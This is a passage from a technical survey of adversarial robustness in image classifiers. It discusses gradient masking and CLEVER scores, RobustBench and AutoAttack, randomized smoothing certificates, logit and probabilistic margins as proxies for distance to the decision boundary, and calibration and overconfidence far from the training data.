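Goodfellow's example used 255 steps per unit, which hardly affects a network's accuracy because it only reduces the input's precision to 8 bits. He also described how masking can arise unintentionally. Sigmoid units, which squash their input into a range from 0 to 1, can become so saturated that the computer rounds their gradient to zero. CLEVER does not detect this, so a user with a high score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

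*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats gradient masking as a matter of degree. Partial masking is harder to notice because it could produce a CLEVER score that is too large but still looks plausible.

### What the CLEVER authors' reply repairs

In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied that CLEVER is for people who know how the network processes its input. If they know that the network rounds its input with a staircase function, they can still give it the rounded image but compute gradients as if the rounding changed nothing. Others had developed this technique, called backward pass differentiable approximation, for attacks.

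They tested it on a 121-layer DenseNet trained on ImageNet, with two transformations that mask gradients. One cut each colour value from 8 bits to 3, and the other applied JPEG compression. With the runner-up class as the target, the average score was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 with the reduced bit depth and 0.115 with JPEG, so the transformations no longer produced a false gain.

Goodfellow had already conceded that a user who knew about the staircase could remove it, but his objection still applies to gradient masking that the user doesn't know about. Weng and colleagues reply that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids saturation in the final softmax, and that its random samples probably escape small areas of masked gradients. Hidden layers could still saturate, however, and all the samples could still miss steep places.

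The corrected score is not a lower limit for the network with the transformation, either. Reducing the bit depth to 3 turns a colour value of 31 into 0 but leaves 32 unchanged. Raising a value from 31 to 32 therefore changes the network's input by 32 levels, and a gradient calculation that ignores the rounding leaves out this jump.

The reply also introduced a second-order score. Let b be the gradient norm of the lead at the image, and let a now be the largest second derivative in any direction within the ball. After a change of length r, the lead is at least F − br − ar²/2, which reaches zero at

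r = (−b + √(b² + 2aF)) / a

In the earlier example, the lead is x² − 1 and the input is at x = 3, so the true distance is 2. With R = 5, the steepest slope in the ball is 16, and the first-order limit is 8/16 = 0.5. The second-order formula, with b = 6 and a = 2, gives 1.12. Both limits are valid because the constants are exact. In a real network, the second-order score also estimates its maximum from samples, so it has the same weakness as the first-order score. On a small CIFAR-10 network, its average was higher than the first-order average for one kind of target and lower for the other two.

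### Standardised tests of robustness

The problem extends beyond CLEVER. Cohen and colleagues note that stronger attacks later broke many defences that their designers had reported as robust. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard to make such mistakes rarer. It measures robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly under every permitted change. Attacks can only give an upper limit on this share, because a network that withstands them may fail under a stronger one.

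The benchmark runs AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. Two follow the gradient and adjust their own step sizes, but they use different loss functions. One of these losses is a form of logit margin that stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by a positive constant. A third attack searches for the smallest change that alters the classification. The fourth uses no gradients, so it is useful against models that mask them. Each attack runs only on the images on which the previous ones failed.

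Croce and colleagues exclude networks whose gradients are generally zero, networks that make random choices and networks that solve an optimisation problem for each input. These designs often make attacks harder to run but don't move the decision boundary farther from the images. AutoAttack flags results that may be unreliable, and outside researchers can submit attacks designed for a particular network.

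*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the results of 186 leaderboard networks published between 2018 and 2024 and compared their ordinary accuracy with that of networks without adversarial training. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The last column covers the 90 networks for which Bunzel found the ordinary accuracy of the same architecture without adversarial training.

| Dataset and permitted change | Networks | Mean accuracy, unchanged images | Mean robust accuracy | Mean loss of ordinary accuracy |
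|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max norm 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, max norm 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, max norm 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The CIFAR-10 network that Bunzel ranks as most robust under the max norm has an accuracy of 93.6% on unchanged images and 75.28% under AutoAttack. The attacks therefore changed the labels of about 18% of all test images from right to wrong. Those failures are certain, but other attacks might also succeed on some of the images where AutoAttack found no failure. The best result in the original RobustBench paper, from March 2021, was 66.56%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) names a different network, by Bartoldson and colleagues, as the current leader.

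*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that a max-norm change of 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors recognise almost all of the altered images. Detectability matters to someone who runs a detector in front of a classifier, but it does not affect where the classifier's boundary lies. An attacker who knows about the detector may also evade it. Weng and colleagues cite work in which the Carlini–Wagner attack got past ten detection methods.

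### Randomized smoothing

A certified radius does not depend on the strength of any attack. Cohen and colleagues obtained such radii for large networks by smoothing the classifier. From any classifier f, they define a new classifier g that gives an image x the label f returns most often when independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to every input value.

Suppose f labels a noisy version of x as class A with probability p_A, and as the next most common class, B, with probability p_B. The label of g then cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

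R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. Earlier researchers had proved guarantees of this kind with smaller radii.

To see where the formula comes from, move the image by a distance r. The whole cloud of noisy images moves with it, and A's share of the cloud may fall. It falls furthest if A's region ends at a flat boundary at right angles to the movement, with the cloud moving towards it. Cohen and colleagues prove that no other arrangement is worse. For A to contain a share p_A of the original cloud, this boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p_A) ahead of x. After the move it is only σΦ⁻¹(p_A) − r ahead, so A's share is at least

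Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ)

By the same reasoning, B's share is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). A is certain to stay in front as long as

Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ

and solving for r gives the radius.

Take σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. A standard normal variable is below 1.28 with probability 0.9 and below −1.28 with probability 0.1, so

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

At exactly that distance, the worst case leaves A and B with half of the cloud each.

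For a linear classifier with two classes, g gives the same labels as f, and the formula gives the exact distance to the boundary. In the worked example at the start, x lies at distance 1. With σ = 0.5, noisy versions of x keep its label with probability Φ(2), or 0.977, so the radius is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Multiplying w and b by 5 doesn't change the radius, because smoothing depends only on the labels f assigns, not on its confidence in them.

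### Why sampling works for smoothing

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues label 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the winning class, then 100,000 more to estimate its probability. From the larger sample they calculate a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence, and put it in the formula with p_B set to 1 minus that bound. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains. In the example, if 90,000 of the 100,000 copies were labelled A, the certified radius would be about 0.63, slightly less than 0.64.

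CLEVER uses random samples to estimate a maximum, which can depend on a tiny area that every sample misses. Smoothing uses them to estimate a probability, which a tiny area cannot change much, and statistical methods can bound the sampling error. However, the resulting guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier g, not to the original classifier f. In the example from Bungert and colleagues, smoothing could label the blue point correctly while f still got it wrong. A certified radius for g is therefore not a lower bound on the input margin of f.

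Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ. In the 2019 experiments, certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speed-up, using a linear approximation of the network near each input. Its guarantees depend on how well it accounts for the error in that approximation.

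A 99.9% confidence level still allows occasional false certificates. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes this as unacceptable for security-critical uses and proposes networks whose Lipschitz guarantees require no sampling.

### What a certified radius leaves open

Certification greatly reduces accuracy. The table gives Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, using their best noise level for each radius. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of images that g labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large.

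| Radius | Accuracy on unchanged images | Certified accuracy | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

More noise permits larger radii but obscures more of the image given to f. A radius of 1 also allows only small changes, such as moving one colour value from its minimum to its maximum or changing 1,000 values by 8 levels out of 255 each.

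An attacker may be able to stop the system from answering even within the radius. The guarantee covers g, but a program has to estimate g's label from samples, and it abstains when the vote is close. A change slightly smaller than the radius can make the vote close enough that the program often abstains.

A guarantee in one norm may also be weak in another. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of 1.74, far outside a radius of 0.64. If every value changes by the same amount, that radius covers changes of only up to about 3/255 per value. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, apply the same formula in the latent space of an image generator, where the radius limits changes to the generator's code and not to the pixels.

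No norm matches meaning exactly. Brightening every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 10/255 would hardly affect what a person sees, yet the change has a length of 2.17. On an MNIST digit, a radius of 3 allows nine pixels to go from black to white, which could draw a thin bar across the top of a 1 and turn it into a 7. A classifier with a certified radius of more than 3 at that image would have to label the result a 1. Croce and colleagues use limits chosen so that changes are small enough that the true label should stay the same, and they describe robustness to such changes as necessary but not sufficient.

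## Predicted probabilities as a measure of distance

An attack or a smoothing procedure has to run the network many times to estimate one input margin, while the logit margin and the probabilistic margin can each be computed from a single run. Whether they can replace the input margin depends on how evenly the network's scores change across the input space.

### When the probability determines the distance

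Suppose that two classes are equally common, and that the inputs of each class form a spherical Gaussian cloud, which thins out at the same rate in every direction. Let μ₀ and μ₁ be the centres of the clouds and σ their common standard deviation. The density of class k at x is proportional to exp(−‖x − μ_k‖² / 2σ²). Dividing one density by the other and taking the logarithm gives

ln(p₁/p₀) = (‖x − μ₀‖² − ‖x − μ₁‖²) / 2σ² = αr

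where r is the distance from x to the plane halfway between the centres, counted as positive on the side of class 1, and α = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖ / σ². The terms in ‖x‖² cancel, so only a linear function of x remains. On the side of class 1, therefore,

p₁ = sigmoid(αr)

probabilistic margin = p₁ − p₀ = tanh(αr/2)

With the centres 1 apart and σ = 0.5, α is 4. At r = 0.5, the ideal probability is 0.88 and the probabilistic margin is tanh(1), or 0.76. We can recover r from the probability by dividing ln(0.88/0.12), which is about 2, by α to get 0.5.

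In *Dynamics to decision*, Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026) trained a network with four hidden units on 20,000 examples from a two-class model of this kind. The network's boundary was on average only 0.02 units from the ideal plane, and its accuracy was 83.67%, compared with 83.69% for the ideal rule.

Even in this model, the probability is hard to convert to a distance far from the boundary. With α = 4, the probability is 0.9975 at a distance of 1.5 and 0.9997 at a distance of 2, so an error of 0.2 percentage points is enough to confuse the two distances. The logit margins at these distances are 6 and 8, which are easy to tell apart.

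With more than two classes, the probabilistic margin has a further weakness because it depends on all the classes, not just the top two. Panahi and colleagues also consider several equally likely Gaussian classes whose centres are all the same distance apart. One logit's lead over another is still proportional to the distance from the plane between those two classes, so the logit margin still gives the input margin. The probabilistic margin, however, can be larger at an input that is closer to the boundary. Suppose that in a three-class model the top class leads both others by 2 logits. Its probability is 0.79, the others have 0.11 each, and the probabilistic margin is 0.68. At a second input, the top class leads one class by 1.9 logits, and the third class has negligible probability. This input is closer to the boundary, but its probabilistic margin is 0.74.

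### Large margins at short distances

The logit difference has the same slope everywhere in the Gaussian model, but its slope varies in a deep network. Suppose one image has a logit margin of 2 and a gradient norm of 1, and another has a logit margin of 4 and a gradient norm of 10. The first-order estimates of their distances to the boundary are 2/1 = 2 and 4/10 = 0.4, so the image with the larger margin is five times closer by this estimate.

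Margins alone can rank inputs by distance only if the slope is similar for all the inputs, or at least does not vary in a way that changes their order.

### Weighting training examples by probabilistic margin

Adversarial training uses much of a network's capacity, so some researchers give more weight to the examples that seem closest to the decision boundary. An earlier method, GAIRAT, measured closeness by counting the steps that a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack needed to change the predicted label. PGD takes repeated small steps along the gradient and pulls the image back whenever the total change exceeds the limit.

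*Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) shows that the number of attack steps needed to change an image's label can be an unreliable measure of its distance from the decision boundary. On one example, PGD stalled and had not succeeded after 50 steps, but a version with momentum and adjustable steps succeeded after about 14. The count also takes only a few values. With a limit of 10 steps, an image that was about to change its label gets the same score as one that is safe.

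They replaced the count with the probabilistic margin of the true class. It runs from −1 to 1 and is negative when the network is wrong. They defined three variants:

- the margin on the original image;
- the margin on the adversarially perturbed image;
- the drop in the true class's probability from the original image to the perturbed one.

They mainly tested the first two and found the margin on the perturbed image slightly better overall. They describe all three as independent of the attack's path, but this is true only for a given perturbed image, because a different attack may end at a different image.

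The raw weight of an example with margin PM is

weight = sigmoid(−γ(PM − β))

where γ sets how sharply the weight falls as the margin grows, and β is the margin at which it equals one half. Wang and colleagues then rescale the weights so that they average 1. For the first 74 epochs they leave every weight at 1, because the margins of a barely trained network carry little information.

The weights depend heavily on γ and β. With ordinary adversarial training, Wang and colleagues used γ = 10 and β = −0.5. An example exactly on the boundary has a raw weight of 0.007, while one with a margin of −1, which the network gets completely wrong, has a weight of 0.99. Training therefore concentrates on examples deep in the wrong region rather than those near the boundary. With TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for an original image and its perturbed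 version, they used γ = 2 and β = 0. These values give the same two examples much more even weights of 0.5 and 0.88.

The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value. MAIL is the paper's name for the weighting method.

| Training method | Unchanged images | PGD | Carlini–Wagner attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.9% | 48.9% | 51.6% | 44.9% |
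| The same with GAIRAT weights | 83.2% | 54.8% | 39.9% | 33.4% |
| The same with MAIL weights | 84.5% | 55.3% | 48.9% | 44.2% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 52.7% | 52.3% | 48.1% |
| TRADES with MAIL weights | 81.8% | 53.7% | 52.9% | 50.6% |

The probabilistic margin clearly works better than the step count, but it is less clear whether it works better than equal weights. When Wang and colleagues added it to ordinary adversarial training, accuracy under PGD rose by more than six points, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell slightly. The gap was wider on SVHN, where accuracy rose from 54.8% to 65.5% under PGD and fell from 46.6% to 41.1% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack accuracy also fell with a larger network on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues suspect that misleading gradients explain GAIRAT's poor results under AutoAttack. Their own method shows a milder version of the same pattern when combined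 with ordinary adversarial training.

With TRADES, the weights raised AutoAttack accuracy by 2.5 points in the table, 3.4 points on SVHN and 0.5 points with the larger network, and lowered it by 0.1 points on CIFAR-100. These gains are useful, but they are weak evidence that the probabilistic margin measures distance, because a rough sorting of the examples seems to be enough to produce similar ones. A cruder scheme with only two weights, 0.8 for small margins and 0.2 for large ones, reached 50.3% under AutoAttack, compared with 50.6% in the table.

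Wang and colleagues also tried logit margins, which gave 49.2%. Yet in the three-class Gaussian model above, the logit margin is the better measure of distance. The probabilistic margin may suit the weighting formula better because its values lie between −1 and 1.

### The 2022 objection

In *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, Holtz, Weng and Mishne (2022) argue that a difference between class probabilities need not correspond to the true distance to the decision boundary, even for points very close to it. They attacked CIFAR-10 images with ten steps of PGD and checked which class the network then predicted. In many cases it was not the class with the second-highest logit on the original image. This happened more often in networks they had trained to be more robust.

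The general point is right, as the example with gradient norms of 1 and 10 shows, but the experiment supports it only indirectly. PGD searches for the change that raises the error most within a fixed limit, so the class it reaches may not be the nearest. Even if the nearest class is not the runner-up, the margin could still rank images correctly by distance.

Their alternative, BiLAW, uses a small auxiliary network to assign each example a weight based on the true class's lead in predicted probability over every other class. The auxiliary network is trained to reduce the main network's adversarial error on a separate validation set. Holtz and colleagues report gains on CIFAR-10 of up to 5% in robust accuracy and 6% in ordinary accuracy over TRADES and other weighting methods. BiLAW still uses only output probabilities, so it doesn't measure distance either, but it avoids the problem by choosing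 weights for their effect on validation error.

### Margin consistency

Ngnawé and colleagues tested directly whether a cheap margin tracks the expensive one. They call a model margin-consistent if, for any two inputs x₁ and x₂,

input margin of x₁ ≤ input margin of x₂ exactly when logit margin of x₁ ≤ logit margin of x₂

The logit margin does not have to be proportional to the distance. It only has to put the inputs in the same order.

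Margin consistency is exactly the condition for detecting fragile inputs with a threshold on the logit margin. Suppose we want to find every input within ε of the boundary. In a margin-consistent model, the largest logit margin among those inputs is a perfect threshold, because every input beyond ε has a larger one. If the model is not margin-consistent, the logit margins put some pair of inputs in the wrong order, like the earlier pair at distances of 1 and 3 with logit margins of 4 and 2. With ε = 2, any threshold that catches the fragile first input also catches the safe second one.

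No large network will meet this condition perfectly, so Ngnawé and colleagues measured how nearly it holds with the Kendall rank correlation:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.75 means that 87.5% of the pairs have the same order under both margins, and a τ of 0 means that half do.

They estimated input margins on all 10,000 test images of both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its predicted label. The resulting distances are upper limits on the true margins. As a check, they compared robust accuracy under AutoAttack with the share of images that were correctly classified and more than 8/255 from the boundary. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR-100. The agreement is reassuring at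 that distance, but both figures come from attacks, so the comparison would miss any error the attacks share.

### Results for adversarially trained networks

The models, most of them from RobustBench, included both convolutional networks and transformers. The table also shows how well the logit margin identified fragile images, whose label the attack could change within the stated distance. The detection score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random fragile image has a smaller logit margin than a random robust one. The last column gives the share of robust images wrongly flagged when the logit-margin threshold catches 95% of the fragile ones.

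| Data and distance | Networks | Kendall τ | Detection score | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max norm 8/255 | 17 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 0.93 to 0.98 | 13% to 33% |
| CIFAR-10, the two exceptions | 2 | 0.28 and 0.43 | 0.67 and 0.83 | 83% and 83% |
| CIFAR-100, max norm 8/255 | 13 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 0.94 to 0.98 | 12% to 30% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm 0.5 | 10 | 0.66 to 0.80 | 0.96 to 0.99 | 6% to 22% |
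| ImageNet, max norm 4/255 | 5 | 0.63 to 0.78 | 0.91 to 0.96 | 25% to 36% |

In 45 of the 47 cases, the logit margin was a good guide to which images an attack could easily change. The correlation did not depend on how robust the network was overall. This is much stronger evidence than the results on weighting, because it compares the margin with a separate estimate of distance for each image.

The two exceptions were the networks of Ding and colleagues (2020) and Xu and colleagues (2023), both trained specifically to enlarge the input margin. Two networks are too few to establish that such training makes the outputs worse at indicating distance. Ding's group also trained a network for the Euclidean norm, and its correlation was 0.66, the lowest of the ten in that row but still well above zero.

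The mismatch in these two networks seems to arise mostly in the hidden layers. When Ngnawé and colleagues replaced the logit margin with the exact latent margin, the correlations rose only from 0.28 to 0.32 and from 0.43 to 0.45. They suggest that margin consistency occurs when the hidden layers stretch distances by a roughly constant factor, at least in the directions that lead straight to the boundary. In the networks they examined, an image's distance to its nearest adversarial example correlated with the distance between the two latent representations, which in turn correlated with the logit margin.

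The latent representations of the two exceptions still contained useful information about distance. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 examples to predict the attack's distance from the latent representation. Its predictions raised the correlations to 0.57 and 0.62. False alarms fell from 83% to 51% for one network and to 33% for the other. This method requires running the attack first to obtain distances for training.

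### Flagging fragile decisions

A deployed system could use the logit margin to send fragile cases to a person or to a slower test, but each network needs its own threshold. Catching 95% of the fragile CIFAR-10 images required a threshold of 1.2 for one network and 11 for another. An image with a logit margin of 5 would therefore count as robust in the first network and fragile in the second.

Ngnawé and colleagues also used the margin to save computing time. They attacked only 500 images, found the logit threshold that best reproduced those results, and applied it to the rest of the test set. This gave accurate estimates of robust accuracy for the margin-consistent networks, but not for the two exceptions.

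This test cannot certify that an image is robust, because at the threshold above it misses 5% of the fragile images, and "fragile" means only that one attack succeeded. The test also does not cover networks without adversarial training. Almost all inputs to such networks lie very close to the boundary, so Ngnawé and colleagues did not consider distance useful for distinguishing them.

The flag may fail on images that an attacker has already altered. Ngnawé and colleagues found very small logit margins on the adversarial examples from their distance search, but this is almost inevitable because the search stops at the boundary, where the top two logits tie. An attacker can push an image further into the wrong region, where the margin grows again. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tests how well the highest predicted probability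 separates ordinary images from images altered by PGD within 2/255. The detection score was 0.37, below the 0.5 of random guessing, so the altered images usually received the more confident predictions.

### Later work on logit margins

Kalita and Singh also prove a limit that holds for every classifier. A change to the input can alter the label only if

logit margin ≤ √2 × length of the resulting change in the logits

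To see why, suppose the margin is 2. To close it, the winner's logit has to fall, or a rival's has to rise, by 2 in total. The shortest such change lowers the winner's logit by 1 and raises the rival's by 1, and has length √2.

They turned this into a test for mild changes: small rotations, noise, blur, JPEG compression, and shifts in brightness and contrast. They apply the changes to a set of calibration images and record √2 times the largest change in the logits for each image. With 99 calibration images and a risk level of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest of these values. A new image passes if its logit margin is above the threshold. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the probability that it passes and one of the mild changes still alters its label is at most 5%. This limit held in all 84 runs.

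The guarantee covers only those six kinds of change, none of which was chosen to fool the network. The 5% is a share of all images, including those that don't pass, so if only 20% pass, up to a quarter of those could change their labels without breaking the guarantee. For this narrower purpose, though, a logit margin can replace repeated runs of the network.

Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, applied both ideas to microscope slides of lung tumours. They gave more training weight to slides with small logit margins, and they report Kendall correlations of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation. These measure agreement between the latent space and the logits. Some agreement is built in, because the latent margin is a logit difference divided by a distance between weight vectors. The correlations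 therefore do not show that predictions with large logit margins are robust to changes in the input slide. Accuracy for one network rose from 92.0% to 95.2%, but with only 143 slides and an uncertainty of about five percentage points on each figure.

### Sensitivity as a sign of the boundary

Some researchers look for the boundary by mapping a network's sensitivity, the largest change in its output per unit of change in the input. Earlier studies had found high sensitivity near decision boundaries and often expressed it as a Lyapunov exponent, a measure from dynamical systems theory that here equals the logarithm of the sensitivity, divided by the number of layers. Both measures peak at the same inputs.

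Panahi and colleagues show that the pattern depends on which output one examines. In the two-class Gaussian model, the sensitivity of the ideal probability is

(α/4) / cosh²(αr/2)

With α = 4, it is 1 at the boundary, 0.42 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.07 at a distance of 1, so a map of it would show the boundary clearly.

The logit in the same model is αr if the network minimises cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Its sensitivity is 4 everywhere, so a map of it would be flat. The ridge at the probability output comes entirely from the sigmoid, which is steepest where the probability is one half. If the network instead learns to output −1 for one class and 1 for the other by minimising squared error, its ideal raw output is tanh(αr/2), and the ridge reappears. The decision boundary is the same in both cases. The logit margin can be used as a measure of distance because its constant slope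 makes it proportional to distance.

With three equally spaced classes, sensitivity can be lower on a boundary than on either side of it. At a point on the boundary between two classes, each has probability a and the third has probability 1 − 2a. Panahi and colleagues prove that sensitivity falls on both sides of the boundary if a is above about 0.379 and rises on both sides if a is below it. At a = 0.35, the third class has a probability of 0.30, so the point is close to where all three regions meet. In a small trained network, sensitivity across the boundary had the predicted minimum at a = 0.35 and the predicted maximum at a = 0.40. The most sensitive direction was perpendicular to the boundary in both cases, so it is a better clue to the boundary than the amount of sensitivity.

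A hidden layer's sensitivity to the input is an even less reliable guide to where the boundary is. Panahi and colleagues construct a classifier with two hidden values, tanh(x₁) and tanh(2(x₁ − 1)), whose output uses only the first. Its boundary is at x₁ = 0, where the hidden layer's sensitivity is 1.01. The sensitivity is higher at x₁ = 1, at 2.04, because the second value changes quickly there, even though that value has no effect on the decision.

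They also found a way to make hidden sensitivity peak at the boundary. In a network that separates two crescent-shaped groups of points, 19.2% of the test points had higher hidden sensitivity than the nearest point on the boundary. Further training with a penalty on this pattern reduced the share to 0.12%. This shows that training can produce the peak, but it doesn't establish that ordinary networks have one. All their experiments used very small networks on artificial data with two input features.

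### Fisher–Rao margins

Another proposal is to measure how far the prediction has to move, not how far the image has to. The Fisher–Rao distance between probability distributions starts from the length of a very small change,

length² = Σ (change in p_c)² / p_c

summed over the classes c. A change of 0.01 therefore counts for more when it happens to a small probability. The length of a longer path is the sum of its small steps.

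With two classes, the distance from a prediction to an even split has a simple formula:

Fisher–Rao distance = arcsin(probabilistic margin)

For the worked example with a probabilistic margin of 0.76, this gives 0.87. The largest possible value is π/2, or about 1.57. Because the arcsine is an increasing function, this distance ranks inputs in the same order as the probabilistic margin. It also has the same weakness, since multiplying the logits by 5 raises the distance from 0.87 to 1.56 without moving the boundary. With more classes, and with paths restricted to predictions that real inputs can produce, the Fisher–Rao distance can differ more from the probabilistic margin, but it is still a distance between predictions.

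De and Säfken, in *The Myth of Robust Classes*, use this geometry to move CIFAR-10 images towards each of the other classes. Their algorithm follows these steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the predicted class's logit lead over the target class.
2. Adjust the gradient so that it gives the largest change in the lead for a given Fisher–Rao length.
3. Take a step of Fisher–Rao length 1 and add the estimated change in the lead to a running total.
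4. Repeat until the label changes, and report the total as the margin.

De and Säfken state that with very small steps and exact calculations, the total equals the overall change in the logit difference. It is therefore not a Fisher–Rao length. If the path ends at the boundary with the target class, the total is just the logit difference at the start, which a single run of the network provides. Their steps are also large, since a length of 1 is almost two thirds of the way from complete certainty to an even split between two classes. The average totals ranged from 42 for cats to 163 for airplanes. A logit lead of 163 would make one class e¹⁶³ times as probable as the other, so the steps were probably too coarse for the totals to be accurate. The printed algorithm also adds the step where it should subtract it, which would increase the lead, though this may only be a misprint.

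De and Säfken's most interesting observation is that a path aimed at one class often entered another class first, which they call shielding. Trucks, ships and airplanes were the most frequent shields, and they were also among the classes whose own images seemed hardest to change. De and Säfken suggest that such a class may look robust because the network assigns it a large part of the input space, not because the network has learned it well. That would be a good reason not to treat a large average margin as evidence of good learning. But they tested only one pretrained classifier, and steps this long can jump over a region or land in one that a shorter path would have missed.

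## Confident predictions far from the training data

A predicted probability can accurately forecast how often the classifier is right even if it is a poor measure of distance to the boundary. Calibration measures how good that forecast is. Researchers check calibration on data that resemble the training set, but a classifier also produces probabilities for inputs unlike any it was trained on.

### Measuring calibration

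Call the highest predicted probability the classifier's confidence. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, among all predictions with confidence p, a share p is correct, for every value of p. With a finite test set, researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

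Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions. In 60 of them its confidence is 0.95 and 51 are right, an accuracy of 0.85. In the other 40 its confidence is 0.60 and 22 are right, an accuracy of 0.55. Then

ECE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08

This classifier got 73 of the 100 predictions right. If it had given every prediction a confidence of 0.73, its expected calibration error (ECE) would have been zero, but those confidences would not have helped anyone find the 27 errors.

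Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the networks of that time were often overconfident. On CIFAR-100, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.85% for a five-layer network of an older design and 16.53% for a more accurate 110-layer ResNet. Calibration error grew with depth and width. They suggested, without claiming proof, that once a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the loss by making the logits larger. In one run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test loss rose.

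Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

They chose T after training, to minimise the loss on held-out examples. For the 110-layer ResNet, this reduced the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. In the worked example from the start, T = 5 undoes the multiplication by 5 and turns the probability of 0.993 back into 0.73. Scaling changes no input's label, so the decision boundary stays where it was. We therefore can't infer input margins from a low ECE, since scaling lowered the ECE without moving the boundary.

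Temperature scaling is still a standard method and a subject of research. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) examines its elementary properties. Das, Dasgupta and Dutta (2025) write in *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* that Guo's group found an ECE "often exceeding 10%" on standard benchmarks. But only four of the 19 networks in the 2017 results exceeded 10%, and all four were trained on CIFAR-100. None of these figures describes a current model.

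Guo and colleagues assumed that the held-out and test examples come from the same distribution. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large 2019 comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse when the data changed.

### Why confidence tends to 1 along a ray

For ReLU networks, the trouble far from the data follows from the geometry. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that almost any input leads to a prediction of near-certainty if one multiplies all its features by a large enough number t. The points tx form a ray that starts at the origin and passes through x. The proof has four steps:

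1. A ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, and each of them is convex, so a straight line that leaves a region cannot enter it again.
2. The ray therefore changes region only finitely many times. Beyond some value of t it stays in one region for good.
3. In that last region every logit is a linear function, so along the ray z_k = t(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k and a_k are the weights and constant for class k.
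4. The lead of class k over class l is t(v_k − v_l)·x + (a_k − a_l). Unless the two slopes are equal, the lead of the class with the steeper slope grows without limit, and its probability tends to 1.

Suppose two classes have logits of 0.10t and 0.05t. At t = 10 the logits are 1 and 0.5, and the confidence is 0.62. At t = 100 they are 10 and 5, and the confidence is σ(5), or 0.993. At t = 200 it is 0.99995. The slopes differ by only 0.05, and that difference may be an accident of training, since no training example was near these points.

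The theorem requires that no two classes have the same weights v in any region, which Hein and colleagues expect to hold for any normally trained network. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. The result covers almost every direction, except those where the two steepest slopes tie exactly. The network may contain convolutions, residual connections and max-pooling, because all of these are piecewise linear. The theorem does not cover a network whose last hidden layer consists of tanh units, because its logits level off, though they may do so at values that give high confidence.

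Temperature scaling cannot prevent confident predictions far from the training data. With T = 5, confidence still reaches 0.993, but at t = 500 instead of t = 100. Refusing to answer when confidence is low does not help either, because these inputs have the highest confidence.

Other classifiers behave differently. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes each logit as a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²), one for each training example x_l. Far from all the examples every term is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of K classes gets a probability near 1/K. Hein and colleagues proved that every probability is within ε of 1/K if the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

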